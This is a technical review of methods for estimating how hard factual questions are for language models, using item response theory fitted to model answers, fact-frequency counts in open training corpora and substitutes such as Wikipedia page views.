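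The two-parameter model can rank items differently from the error rate even when every model has answered every question, because its estimates depend on which models were right. This can improve the ranking only if there are enough models to estimate discrimination reliably.

A common scale for difficulty and ability helps predict how a particular model will do on an item. An 80% error rate among small models is a poor guide to a much stronger model's chance of success. If the item's difficulty is 2 and the stronger model's ability is 3, the Rasch model predicts a 73% chance. Evaluators can also use the scale to shorten tests by giving each model the items whose difficulty is closest to its ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten such items were enough to recover a model's score on several of their tests.

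### Scoring abstentions as errors

Most IRT models take only right and wrong answers, so an evaluator has to decide what to do when a model says "I don't know". The usual choice is to count it as wrong. Suppose that 100 models answer two items:

| | Right | Hallucinated | Abstained | Error rate, abstentions wrong | Error rate, abstentions left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item X | 40 | 60 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
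| Item Y | 40 | 10 | 50 | 60% | 20% |

If abstentions count as wrong, X and Y get the same Rasch difficulty, even though X produces six times as many hallucinations. The score measures how often models fail to give the right answer, which is a reasonable definition of difficulty, but it combines hallucinations and abstentions, which are very different kinds of failure.

Leaving out the abstentions makes Y look much easier than X, which is probably also misleading. *A Two-Dimensional Multiple-Choice Model Accounting for Omissions*, a paper on human testing, explains that the bias from missing answers depends mostly on how many are missing and on whether the reasons they are missing can be ignored. The reasons can't be ignored here, because models tend to abstain when they would otherwise have been wrong.

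Abstention distorts the ranking more when it is more selective. If a model abstained on every question, it would add one error to each and leave the order unchanged. But if it abstained only on questions about living people, perhaps because its developer trained it to be careful about privacy, those questions would look harder than they are.

A better solution is to treat willingness to answer as a separate trait. *A multidimensional latent class IRT model for non-ignorable missing responses* (2014) did this for people taking a test of mathematics, logic and verbal comprehension. For a group of mostly mathematical items, whether people answered depended clearly on their ability, but for the rest it depended only weakly. Ignoring unanswered items changed the conclusions about how stable and accurate the item difficulties were. For language models, an analyst could fit one difficulty for attempting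 an item and another for getting it right once attempted.

### Small or uneven pools of models

Nobody knows the true difficulty of a real question, so it is natural to test estimators on simulated data. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated tables of answers under three IRT models, using realistic item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used tests. They compared marginal maximum likelihood, MCMC, variational inference and a neural-network estimator across 18,000 simulation conditions.

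The classical estimators could become unworkable on large tests. The estimators that could handle large tests could give unreliable results for individual items and model rankings when the pool of models was small or its abilities were not normally distributed. These problems are likely to occur together in practice, because a typical AI test has thousands of items and far fewer test-takers than a school exam. The pool is also often uneven. If it contains many small open models and a few very strong commercial ones, it may have hardly any models of intermediate ability, which would give the most information about moderately hard items.

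The simulations probably show IRT at its best, because IRT models generated the artificial answers. Real language models can break IRT's assumptions. The results are a reason to be cautious about difficulties fitted from very small pools of models, such as the 21 used in the comparison with student examinations. They are less of a concern for the thousands of models that Kordi and colleagues used.

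### The same question in another language

If difficulty depended only on the question, translating a test might make the whole test harder or easier but should change little else. Dhar and colleagues tested this with 102 models on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 models on Global MMLU in seven languages. They estimated each question's difficulty separately in each language.

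The average rank correlation between two languages was only about 0.5 on each test. On the mathematics problems, the correlation was 0.72 between German and Russian but 0.19 between French and Telugu. On Global MMLU, the correlation was higher in science and medicine (0.59) than in other subjects (0.49), which include business and the humanities.

They then looked for individual items whose difficulty had shifted. They put each language on the same scale as English using the quarter of the items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages, which removed the general effect of a language being harder for the models. An average of 48% of the remaining MGSM items and 32% of the remaining Global MMLU items showed a statistically significant shift from English. Swahili had the highest share on Global MMLU, at 69%. Across both tests, the average shift would change a model's chance of a right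 answer by about 22 percentage points.

Since the models and the underlying questions were the same in every language, a difficulty score has to be reported with the wording of the question as well as the pool of models. Imperfect translations probably caused some of the shifts. All the models also had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may be more consistent. Still, difficulties fitted in English may not apply to a Swahili version of the same test.

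### Models that share errors

IRT assumes that models' answers to an item are independent, given their abilities and the item's difficulty. Related models break this assumption. If a hundred models are all versions of ten originals, and versions of the same original always give the same answer, the pool contains only ten independent respondents. With a 50% chance of a correct answer, the standard error of the item's estimated difficulty is then 0.63, rather than the 0.2 expected from a hundred independent models. Takayama and Shimizu analysed 6,544 leaderboard entries, but they note that this is not the number of independently developed model families.

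Shared errors also change what the difficulty score means. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) studied whether language models agree with one another more than they should. The errors of 72 models on MMLU seemed strongly related until the analysis allowed items to differ in difficulty. Most of the apparent relationship then disappeared, and some of it reversed.

Models may fail on the same questions because those questions are hard, or because the models share a weakness that shows up in the fitted estimates as difficulty. To investigate, Jo and colleagues first fitted difficulties using only OpenAI models, then gradually added models from other developers. With OpenAI models alone, many questions seemed either very easy or very hard, and there was no sign of shared behaviour beyond what the difficulties explained. As the pool became more varied, the difficulties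 became less extreme, and the OpenAI models agreed with each other more than the difficulties could explain.

If most of the models in the pool come from one developer, a fact missing from that developer's training data will look hard. A varied pool helps, but it can't reveal a gap that every developer shares, because all the models will fail the question and it will just look hard.

Items can be related to each other too. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of this among Open LLM Leaderboard items, using results from more than 4,000 models. In a test of factual knowledge, five questions about the same little-known film could be related in this way, since a model that has learned about the film may answer all five correctly. Five right answers would then be weaker evidence of general ability than the IRT model assumes.

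### Models that favour particular items

A single difficulty score also fails if the hard items differ from model to model. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 1,348 models on 5,761 BBH items. Two of the models, versions of Phi and DeepSeek, differed by only 14 right answers in total, but on 2,158 items one was right and the other was wrong.

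The 37% disagreement is weaker evidence against the Rasch model than it may seem, because two equally able models with a 50% chance on every item would disagree on half of them by luck alone. Systematic patterns are better evidence. In a task called Web of Lies, two models shared no order of difficulty. One got all 122 items whose answer was "Yes" right and all 128 items whose answer was "No" wrong, and the other did the reverse.

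Luo and colleagues represented such patterns by placing every model and item on a two-dimensional map. In their version of IRT, a model's chance of success depends on its overall ability, the item's difficulty and the distance between the model and the item on the map. In a separate analysis of 100 models, adding the map improved predictions of held-back answers even though they had already allowed each model to do better or worse on particular tasks and particular correct answers.

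The Yes/No patterns seem to depend heavily on the test's format, and they should matter less when models write out a name or a date. But factual tests probably have interactions of their own. For a model trained on a lot of Arabic text, such as Jais 3, facts about the Gulf may be easy and facts about rural Sweden hard, while the reverse is true for another model of the same overall ability. Fitting each subject separately would reduce this problem. Hofmann and colleagues got worse results when they fitted all six of their tests together than when they fitted each one separately.

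Asking language models the same questions repeatedly is a direct way to check the Rasch model. If one language model is reliably more likely to answer item X correctly than item Y, and another is reliably more likely to answer Y correctly than X, the Rasch model is wrong for that pair of items.

### Wrong answer keys

Wrong answer keys make questions look very hard, so even a few could affect conclusions about obscure facts. If all of SimpleQA's estimated 130 faulty questions ended up in the hardest tenth of the benchmark, they would make up 30% of that tenth.

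The Rasch model can't distinguish a wrong answer key from a hard question, since it only counts right answers. Looking at which models were right can help, because models that do well on the rest of the test should answer a sound question correctly more often than models that do badly. Stanford AIMS Lab describes work by Truong and colleagues, who searched nine tests for questions that violated this and related patterns. Human experts checked the 50 most suspicious questions in each test and found that up to 42 of the 50 were faulty. Hofmann and colleagues similarly found that many questions with low discrimination had wrong labels.

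Low discrimination also makes the difficulty estimate from the two-parameter model unreliable. If the chance of success hardly changes with ability, the ability that would give a 50% chance can be almost any number. In Takayama and Shimizu's analysis of MMLU, 121 of the 270 high school mathematics items had no positive relationship with ability, compared with 5 of the 193 items on high school government and politics.

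A flagged item isn't always faulty. A question about a widespread myth may show the same pattern if better models have learned the myth more thoroughly. Someone should check the answer key before deleting flagged items, because deleting them all could remove questions that are hard even though they ask about a well-known fact.

### Items that every model or no model gets right

An item's maximum-likelihood difficulty is minus infinity if every model gets it right and plus infinity if every model gets it wrong. Analysts can delete these items, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did, or use a prior to get finite values. When every model has attempted every item, however, the prior gives the same Rasch difficulty to all items that no model answered correctly.

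Deleting these items makes sense for comparing models, because they don't help distinguish between them. But it is a serious mistake in a study of rare facts, since the items that all models miss are likely to include many of the most obscure ones.

Adding more models of the same kind may not help much in separating very hard items. If 100 independent models each have a 1% chance of answering an item correctly, there is a 37% chance that none of them will. If each has a 0.1% chance, there is a 90% chance that none will. Two items can therefore easily both score zero even though each model is ten times as likely to answer one of them correctly. Stronger models could separate some of these items, as could corpus frequency, which doesn't depend on answers.

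### Circularity

A difficulty score computed from wrong answers will predict those same wrong answers, even if the items don't differ in difficulty. Suppose ten models answer every item by tossing a coin, so no item is harder than any other and each model's mistakes are unpredictable. If each item's error rate across all ten models is used to predict the mistakes of one of them, the expected AUROC is still 0.68.

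This happens because the model's own answer is one of the ten in the error rate, so each of its mistakes raises the score of the item it got wrong. The result is slightly higher than the AUROC of GPT-5's difficulty ratings, but it comes entirely from noise. With 100 models the expected AUROC falls to 0.56, which is still above the correct value of 0.5. Using Rasch difficulty instead of the error rate would give the same AUROC, since the two rank the items identically.

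The analyst should leave the tested model's whole family out of the fit, as Hofmann and colleagues did. Removing only the tested model isn't enough if a near-copy of it stays in, because the copy will have made many of the same mistakes.

A fair test should also use outcomes that were not part of the fit. To predict how often models accept false statements, the analyst could fit difficulties to one group of models' answers to plain questions, then give a different group false statements about the same facts. To predict hallucination, the analyst should record the new models' abstentions separately from their wrong answers. Otherwise the test will only show that different models fail to answer the same items correctly.

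These precautions matter most when comparing fitted difficulty with corpus frequency. Corpus counts use no model's answers, so fitted difficulty has an unfair advantage if it was estimated from the same answers it is used to predict.

Fitted difficulty may still do better in a fair comparison, because it reflects anything that makes models fail, including misleading text, ambiguous wording and tempting wrong answers. But it doesn't identify the cause. If a model gets an item with high fitted difficulty wrong, we learn only that other models tend to get it wrong too.

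## How is a fact's frequency in training text counted?

Researchers usually measure how often a model has encountered a fact by counting the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer. The count depends on several choices, such as whether to match names as text or identify the person or place each name refers to. For a rare fact, a poor choice can give a count of zero even though the fact is in the training text.

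### From a question to a count

Much later work builds on a method from *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023). One of the paper's examples is the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", with the accepted answers Florence, City of Florence and Italy.

The first step was to run an entity linker, a program that finds names in the training text and matches each one to a database entry, so that "Dante" counts as a mention of Dante Alighieri. The second was to save a list of the documents that mention each entity. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text from five corpora took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

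They then ran the linker on the question together with its accepted answers, because the extra context made it more accurate. The most common entity among the answers, Florence, became the answer entity. Of the entities in the question, they chose Dante because it shares the most documents with Florence. The count is the number of documents that contain both entities. If Dante appeared in documents 3, 8, 15 and 21, and Florence in documents 8, 9, 21 and 40, the count would be 2.

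A document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. The method relies on a 2018 finding by Elsahar and colleagues that text mentioning a fact's subject and object often also states the fact. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, call this approximation "quite accurate", but that seems to overstate its accuracy for whole web documents. Kandpal and colleagues took 300 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset and read one of the counted documents for each. They found that 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

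The share of counted documents that state the fact probably varies between questions, so the counts may put questions in the wrong order. A page that mentions a film and its director is likely to say who directed it, while a page that mentions a politician and a city may be about a speech there. If the share were one third for every question, the counts would be three times too high, but the order would still be right.

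### Subject, answer or both?

Counting only the documents that mention Dante is simpler, but it gives every question about him the same count, including one about his mother's name. Counting only the documents that mention Florence gives the same count to every question whose answer is Florence.

Kandpal and colleagues found that both of these simpler counts correlated with models' accuracy across all questions. Among questions whose subject and answer shared fewer than five documents, neither did. They conclude that the simpler counts seem to work only because common entities also appear together more often. (Accuracy on such rare facts is low anyway, which leaves less variation for any count to predict.)

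Studies of models' internal workings differ on which count correlates most strongly with their measures. Merullo and colleagues measured how well a simple linear formula captures how a model gets from subjects to answers, for relations such as a country and its capital. The formula's quality had a correlation of 0.82 with co-occurrence counts, 0.66 with subject counts and 0.59 with answer counts. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) used a related measure on OLMo 3 7B and found rank correlations of 0.46 for co-occurrence counts, 0.14 for subject counts and 0.57 for answer counts. Neither result shows which count best predicts correct answers.

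Another option is to divide the co-occurrence count by the subject count. Suppose Dante appears in 200,000 documents, 30,000 of which mention Florence, while a forgotten painter appears in ten documents that all mention Florence. The proportion is 15% for Dante and 100% for the painter. This proportion measures how closely the two names are associated in the text, which is different from how obscure the fact is.

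### Searching for strings

Entity linking is slow, so many researchers search for names as strings. The search tools don't read the whole corpus for every query. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, use a suffix array, which is a list of every starting position in the text, sorted by the text that follows it. For the word "banana", the sorted list is:

1. a
2. ana
3. anana
4. banana
5. na
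6. nana

The two occurrences of "ana" in "banana" are next to each other in the list, at entries 2 and 3. The program therefore only has to find the first and last matching entries. It can find each by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A query on a corpus of that size takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

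*What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) uses an inverted index instead. Like the index of a book, it lists where each word appears, in this case by document. A search for two names compares their lists to find the documents that contain both. The result is a count of documents, whereas a suffix array counts every occurrence. An essay that mentions Dante 50 times adds 1 to the document count and 50 to the occurrence count.

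Searches for two names at once limit how far apart the names can be, which matters for rare facts. Infini-gram's public search service finds two strings together only if they are at most 100 tokens apart by default, and users can raise the limit to at most 1,000, according to its documentation, *API Endpoint*. The search may miss a biography that gives the person's name at the top and the birthplace several paragraphs later.

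The tool also estimates some counts from a sample. If one of the strings has more than 50,000 matches, the tool examines a random 50,000 of the documents that contain that string. Suppose "Florence" appears in 10 million documents, 100 of which also mention an obscure painter. The sample covers 0.5% of the documents, so there is a 61% chance that it contains none of those 100, which would make the painter's count zero. Raising the limit to its maximum of 500,000 reduces that chance to below 1%. This error is most likely when the subject is obscure and the answer is common, as in many questions about where someone was born.

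In an index of tokens, matches must follow token boundaries, so a search for "a" counts the word but not the letter inside other words. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) indexes the raw bytes of the text instead, which makes searches more flexible.

String counts can cover questions that have no named subject. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, give the example of asking who said "I think, therefore I am". They count every run of up to five consecutive tokens in the question, then average the counts. Another of their examples asks who wrote the Communist Manifesto, published on 21 February 1848. Some of its three-token runs have these total counts in RedPajama, a public corpus of about 1.3 trillion tokens:

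| Three-token run | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| "Published on Feb" | 12,812 |
| "on Feb 21" | 28,923 |
| "21, 1848" | 4,649 |
| "for the Communist" | 56,306 |
| "Manifesto" (one word, three tokens) | 1,616,091 |

The average of these five is about 344,000, and 94% of the total comes from "Manifesto". An average like this mostly reflects the most common phrase in the question and doesn't directly measure how often the training text names Marx and Engels as the authors.

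### Why aliases mislead

Suppose a question is about the city of Buffalo, New York. *LMEnt* gives the example of an article about the American football player Josh Allen, in which "Buffalo" sometimes means the city and sometimes his team, the Buffalo Bills. A search for "Buffalo" counts both, along with articles about the animal. A search for "Buffalo, New York" avoids these false matches but misses references to the city as "the city", "his hometown" or just "Buffalo".

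Searching for aliases as well can make the count less accurate. The city's aliases in Wikidata include "The Queen City" and "City of Light", which are also nicknames for Cincinnati and Paris.

*LMEnt*'s corpus is a copy of English Wikipedia with 3.6 billion tokens, plus annotations that record which entity each mention refers to. The annotations come from three sources:

- Hyperlinks are the most reliable source because human editors added them, but Wikipedia's guidelines recommend linking only the first mention in an article.
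- An entity linker finds further names and gives each match a confidence score.
- Coreference resolution, which groups expressions that refer to the same thing, connects "the team" to "Buffalo Bills".

The programs process each article before it is split into passages for training, so they can match "Allen" alone in the second passage to the full name in the first. Together, the three sources give 400 million mentions of about 7 million entities.

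*LMEnt* compares its index with string search on 1,000 entities. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each passage in a random sample, up to 100 per entity and method, really mentioned the entity. The index retrieved more correct passages than string search for 66.3% to 80.4% of entities, depending on the kind of string search. The index's precision, the share of retrieved passages that are correct, stayed above 97% however many passages were retrieved. String search's precision fell to 84% when it was case-sensitive and used only the entity's main name, and to 27% when it ignored capitals and included aliases. A manual check of 112 mentions in the index found three errors.

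The comparison doesn't show how complete the counts are for common entities. When both methods find thousands of passages, the test compares only 100 from each, so the more precise method will usually win even if it finds fewer passages. The judging instructions also required an explicit name, so the test gives little credit for correctly linking "the team" or "his hometown". Wikipedia is probably an easy case, too, since most of the web has no comparable system of links.

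Computing time is the main obstacle to using *LMEnt*'s method on a modern corpus. Entity linking and coreference resolution took five days on eight H100 graphics processors. At that rate, the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train OLMo 3 would take the same processors about 28 years. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, indexed all of that text for string search in seven days on 16 machines. Before counting, they had GPT-4.1 remove ambiguous aliases, such as "us" for the United States. This should improve precision, but the count misses mentions that use a removed alias.

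Even an accurate count of an entity's mentions doesn't show which names the text used. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models the same questions with different names for the subject. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. Accuracy was related both to the frequency of the name in the question and to the entity's total frequency under all its names. The total often helped predict accuracy even after the researchers accounted for the frequency of the particular name, so both counts are worth recording.

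### Documents or training sequences?

Counting by whole document is convenient, but models are usually trained on fixed-length sequences, so a long document may be split, with Dante in one sequence and Florence in another. Merullo and colleagues wrote a program that counts pairs of terms within the actual training sequences. It searched about 2 trillion tokens for 10,000 terms in roughly a day on 900 processors.

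Their counts were very close to whole-document counts, which overstated co-occurrence by only about 6% (the best-fitting line had a slope of 0.94). The difference could matter more for rare facts. Elazar and colleagues found that the longest document in both RedPajama and the Pile, an older public corpus, is an encyclopedia with more than 28 million tokens. A document that long will mention many pairs of unrelated entities, and each pair gets a count of at least 1.

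### Logarithms and zeros

Counts vary widely, so researchers usually take logarithms or group questions into bins, such as 1 to 10 documents and 10 to 100. Ten more documents should make far more difference for a fact that appears in ten than for one that appears in 10,000. Taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the questions, so it doesn't affect a rank correlation between individual counts and errors.

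Taking the logarithm of counts before averaging them, rather than after, can change which group of facts ranks higher. Suppose one group of two facts has counts of 0 and 9,999, and another has counts of 500 and 500. The first group has the higher average count (about 5,000 against 500), and taking the logarithm of the averages keeps that order. If we instead replace each count $c$ by $\log_{10}(1 + c)$ before averaging, the second group has the higher average (2.7 against 2.0). In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, the correlation for co-occurrence was 0.46 with the logarithm taken after averaging and 0.42 with it taken before.

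The logarithm of zero is undefined, so facts with no matches need special handling. Adding 1 to every count, as above, keeps these facts in the analysis and makes the step from 0 to 1 modest. Adding a tiny constant instead can make that step much larger. Zhang and colleagues add $10^{-8}$ in one of their scores, which divides the count of each run of tokens by the count of the same run without its last token, then averages the logarithms of these ratios. If the shorter run occurs ten times, the logarithm is about −2.3 when the full run occurs once and −20.7 when it never occurs, so a single missing run can dominate a question's average.

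Kandpal and colleagues discarded questions with a count of zero because the zero probably came from an entity-linking error. That may be right for trivia questions, most of which are about fairly well-documented facts. In a test of rare facts, the same rule could remove many of the most obscure items, as would deleting items that every model fails in an IRT analysis.

A count of zero can also mean that the search failed. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) records "no usable count" separately from a successful search with no matches. This seems clearly better than recording both as zero, because a failed search is no evidence that a fact is rare.

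### What the counts leave out

**Repeated copies.** Elazar and colleagues found that more than 60% of the documents in the Pile, and about half of those in RedPajama, are duplicates. The Pile deliberately includes some sources several times. If a model trains on every copy, each one exposes it to the fact again. But ten copies of one page probably teach a model less than ten pages that state the fact in different ways, though both give a count of ten. Counting distinct documents as well would distinguish the two cases.

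**Filtering and reweighting.** Developers remove some text before training and use some sources more heavily than others. If source $k$ has $c_k$ passages about a fact and training goes through that source $w_k$ times, the number of passages the model sees is

$$\sum_k w_k c_k$$

Suppose ten Wikipedia passages and ten web pages mention a fact. If training goes through Wikipedia three times but uses only a random half of the web pages, the fact comes up about 35 times in training, though a search of the corpus would count 20. The searchable corpus may also differ from the training data. Zhang and colleagues had to leave out RedPajama's books for copyright reasons, so a fact found mainly in books would be undercounted.

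A total count doesn't show when a fact appeared during training, which matters because the gains from each appearance partly fade as training continues. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) addresses this by counting mentions up to the point where each version of a model was saved.

**Later training.** Most developers follow the main training run with smaller stages that use selected high-quality text and examples of following instructions. Nishida and colleagues counted only text from the main run, so they tested OLMo 2 models saved before the later stages. Mozafari and colleagues included two later stages in their counts, but they tested instruction-tuned models, which had also learned from examples missing from those counts. The main run supplies the vast majority of the tokens, so leaving out later data should matter little for most facts,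 but it could matter a great deal for a fact that appears only in that data.

**Paraphrase.** A sentence saying that the author of the *Divine Comedy* was a Florentine by birth gives Dante's birthplace, but a search for "Dante" and "Florence" won't find it. Coreference resolution finds more of these indirect mentions, though they may help the model less. For facts that appeared in at least ten passages, a model trained on *LMEnt*'s corpus answered correctly slightly more often when a larger share of the passages named both entities explicitly, but this correlation doesn't show that the explicit names caused the difference.

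A model may be able to infer a fact that no passage states. If it has learned that Dante was born in Florence and that Florence is in Italy, it may be able to say which country he was born in. A count of passages mentioning Dante and Italy would miss this inference. Frequency itself can also help a model guess. In OLMo 2's training text, larger countries tend to appear more often (the correlation between log area and log frequency is 0.62). A model could therefore do fairly well at saying which of two countries is larger by choosing the name it has encountered more often, even if it has learned neither country's area.

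### Which models have open training data?

Exact counts are possible only if the developer has published the training data. Among recent models, OLMo 3 and 3.1 from the Allen Institute for AI are the clearest example because researchers can search the main training text and the text from two later stages. OLMo 2's training data is also open, and infini-gram provides ready-made indexes of it. Older options include Pythia, trained on the Pile, and RedPajama-INCITE. *LMEnt* also lists SmolLM, LLM360 and some NVIDIA models as released with their training data.

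Outside researchers can count how often a fact appeared in a model's training text only if that text is public. The companies behind the Claude, GPT and Gemini models haven't released theirs, and neither have the companies behind Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, although those models can be downloaded. Researchers who test any of these models have to use a substitute for the count, such as Wikipedia page views.

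## What can replace training counts when the data are secret?

Several easily obtained figures can stand in for a training count. Most separate famous entities from obscure ones fairly well but are much worse at ranking the obscure ones. Wikipedia page views, the usual choice, have a rank correlation of about 0.75 with training counts across a mix of famous and obscure entities, but only about 0.1 among the rarest. For rare facts, counting in an open corpus is probably the best option, although the evidence for it comes mostly from better-known facts.

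### Counts from an open corpus

If a developer keeps its corpus secret, researchers can count documents in a public one and assume that the two are similar. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to TriviaQA questions in five open corpora. The rank correlations between counts were 0.94 to 0.97 among ROOTS, the Pile, C4 and OpenWebText, which different groups had collected independently, and 0.87 to 0.91 between those four and Wikipedia. A secret corpus could differ more, for example if the developer has licensed many books. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) called it an open question whether frequencies in open corpora match those in private ones.

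The high correlations are also weaker evidence about rare facts, because most TriviaQA facts appear in 100 to 100,000 documents. Chance affects the counts of rare facts much more. Suppose that corpora of a certain size contain, on average, six documents about one obscure fact and three about another. If the documents are a random sample of the web, about 20% of such corpora will contain at least as many documents about the second fact as about the first.

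A small open corpus will also miss many rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues estimated counts for GPT-3 by scaling up counts from OpenWebText to the size of GPT-3's training data. This gives an estimate of zero for any fact missing from OpenWebText. If a fact appears in ten documents of a secret corpus, and the open corpus resembles a random 5% of it, there is a 60% chance that the open corpus doesn't contain the fact.

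*Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) tested whether counts from Dolma, OLMo's training corpus, also help explain the behaviour of other developers' models. It used facts that can be stated in either direction, such as that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona. OLMo 2 models confirmed such facts more often when the more frequently mentioned person came first. So did Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, whose training data are undisclosed. Llama confirmed 73.7% of marriages when the more frequently mentioned spouse came first and 55.4% when the other did, while Qwen confirmed 32.0% and 22.1%.

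Dolma counts therefore seem to distinguish common from rare names for these models too. But the test compared names that had at least 100,000 occurrences with those that had fewer than 1,000, so it doesn't show that the counts can rank rare names against each other. In questions about which places border each other, the pattern also reversed in both models for the rarest places.

Search engines cover more text than any open corpus. In *All Entities are Not Created Equal*, Deshmukh, Umadi and colleagues (2024) found that the number of Google hits for a phrase had a rank correlation of 0.95 to 0.96 with its count in each of four large open corpora. But their phrases varied widely, from a most common group that included "the film" to a rarest group that included "the Baton Rouge police chief and the serial murder task force". Almost any measure would put those two in the right order, so the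 correlation is much less impressive than it looks.

### Wikipedia page views

*When Not to Trust Language Models* popularised page views as a substitute, using monthly views of an entity's Wikipedia page to estimate how often people discuss it on the web. Page views are free and don't depend on any particular model. But like a count of the subject alone, they are the same for every fact about an entity. *LMEnt* found that its models' accuracy was more closely related to how often the subject and answer appeared together than to the page views of either.

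*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) treats page views as roughly proportional to the frequency of knowledge in web data, then uses them to estimate how popular a fact must be before a model learns it reliably. Proportionality is a stronger assumption than a high rank correlation. If a tenfold increase in page views went with only a threefold increase in mentions, page views would still rank facts perfectly by mentions, but the estimated thresholds would be on the wrong scale.

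*The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.814 between the popularity of 525 Wikipedia concepts and their counts in the Pile. One of the three least popular was "Dark Souls (video game)", with a popularity of 27 and a count of 49. The game is famous, so both figures probably reflect how rarely anyone uses that exact title with the brackets. Errors that affect both measures in the same way raise the correlation.

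Mozafari and colleagues provide the most informative test, because they had the complete training text of the models they studied. They sampled 5,000 Wikidata entities of each of five types (people, locations, organisations, works of art and products) and counted how often each entity's names appeared in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train OLMo 3 7B and OLMo 3.1 32B. For each type, they kept the 200 entities with the lowest counts and the 200 with the highest, 2,000 in total. They then added up each entity's page views from July 2015 to the end of 2024, when the training text ends.

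The average rank correlation between page views and training counts across the five entity types was 0.755. It was 0.408 among the entities with the highest counts and 0.101 among those with the lowest. For rare entities, the correlation was near zero for people (0.003) and locations (−0.022), but 0.269 for products.

### Why a narrow range lowers correlations

The correlation could have fallen from 0.755 to 0.101 even if page views are no noisier a measure for rare entities. Any imperfect measure correlates less well when the things it ranks are more alike, an effect called restriction of range.

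Suppose that the logarithm of an entity's page views equals the logarithm of its training count plus a random error. If the log counts have a standard deviation of $s$ and the errors have a standard deviation of $e$, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is

$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}$$

If $s$ and $e$ are both 1, the correlation is 0.71. If we keep only entities with similar counts, so that $s$ falls to 0.2, the correlation drops to 0.20, even though page views are as accurate as before.

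The way Mozafari and colleagues chose their entities has the opposite effect on the overall figure. For each type, they left out the 4,600 entities in the middle, which are the hardest to tell apart from their neighbours. If a measure put all 200 common entities above all 200 rare ones but ordered each group at random, its overall rank correlation would already be 0.75. With perfect separation between the groups, the overall correlation is

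$$\rho = 0.75 + 0.125\,(\rho_{\text{rare}} + \rho_{\text{common}})$$

For people, page views have a correlation of 0.003 within the obscure group and 0.557 within the well-known group. The formula gives 0.82, the same correlation that Mozafari and colleagues found. Page views seem to separate well-known people from obscure ones almost perfectly, but not to rank the obscure ones at all. The overall correlation would probably be well below 0.755 in a random sample of Wikidata entities.

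Restriction of range helps explain the low correlation of 0.101, but a test made up entirely of rare facts has the same narrow range, so 0.101 is a better guide than 0.755 to how well page views would order its items.

### Asking the model what is popular

A language model's judgments of entities' popularity may reflect how often those entities appeared in its training data. Mozafari and colleagues collected these judgments in two ways. They asked the model to rate each entity's popularity from 0 to 1,000 and averaged three ratings. They also asked it which of two entities was more popular, took the majority of three answers, and used the Bradley–Terry model to convert these pairwise choices into a score for each entity.

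The Bradley–Terry model gives each entity $i$ a strength $s_i$. The probability that $i$ beats $j$ in a comparison depends on the difference between their strengths:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

This is the Rasch model's formula, with a second entity in place of the test item. Fitting works the same way, with each entity's number of wins in place of the number of right answers.

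Suppose a model compares four painters. A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A. A and B have two wins each, and C and D have one each. The fitted strengths are 1.10 for A and B and 0 for C and D, which gives A a 75% chance of beating D, so A's loss to D was mildly surprising.

If every pair is compared equally often, Bradley–Terry strengths rank entities in the same order as their win counts, for the same reason that Rasch difficulty follows the error rate. Counting wins would therefore have given Mozafari and colleagues the same rank correlations. The Bradley–Terry model is more useful when some comparisons are missing, because it accounts for the strength of each entity's opponents. Skipping comparisons could save a lot of computing. Comparing all pairs of 2,000 entities takes about 2 million comparisons, but giving each entity 20 opponents takes only 20,000.

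The average rank correlations with training counts were:

| Measure | All entities | Rarest 200 of each type | Commonest 200 of each type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |
| Direct ratings, 7B model | 0.614 | 0.235 | 0.302 |
| Direct ratings, 32B model | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.358 |
| Pairwise judgments, 7B model | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 |
| Pairwise judgments, 32B model | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |

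The 32B model's pairwise judgments did best in all three columns. Their advantage over page views among rare entities is too large to be chance, and restriction of range can't explain it, since both measures ranked the same entities. But a correlation of 0.308 is still low. The judgments would order roughly 60% of pairs of rare entities correctly, compared with 53% for page views and 50% for random guessing.

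Part of the advantage may come from how Mozafari and colleagues counted mentions. They searched for names as strings, so an obscure person who shares a name with someone better known could get a high count. The model is given the same name and may rate that person as popular, while the person's Wikipedia page gets few views. This would favour the model's ratings even if they were no better than page views at estimating how often the text mentions the right person.

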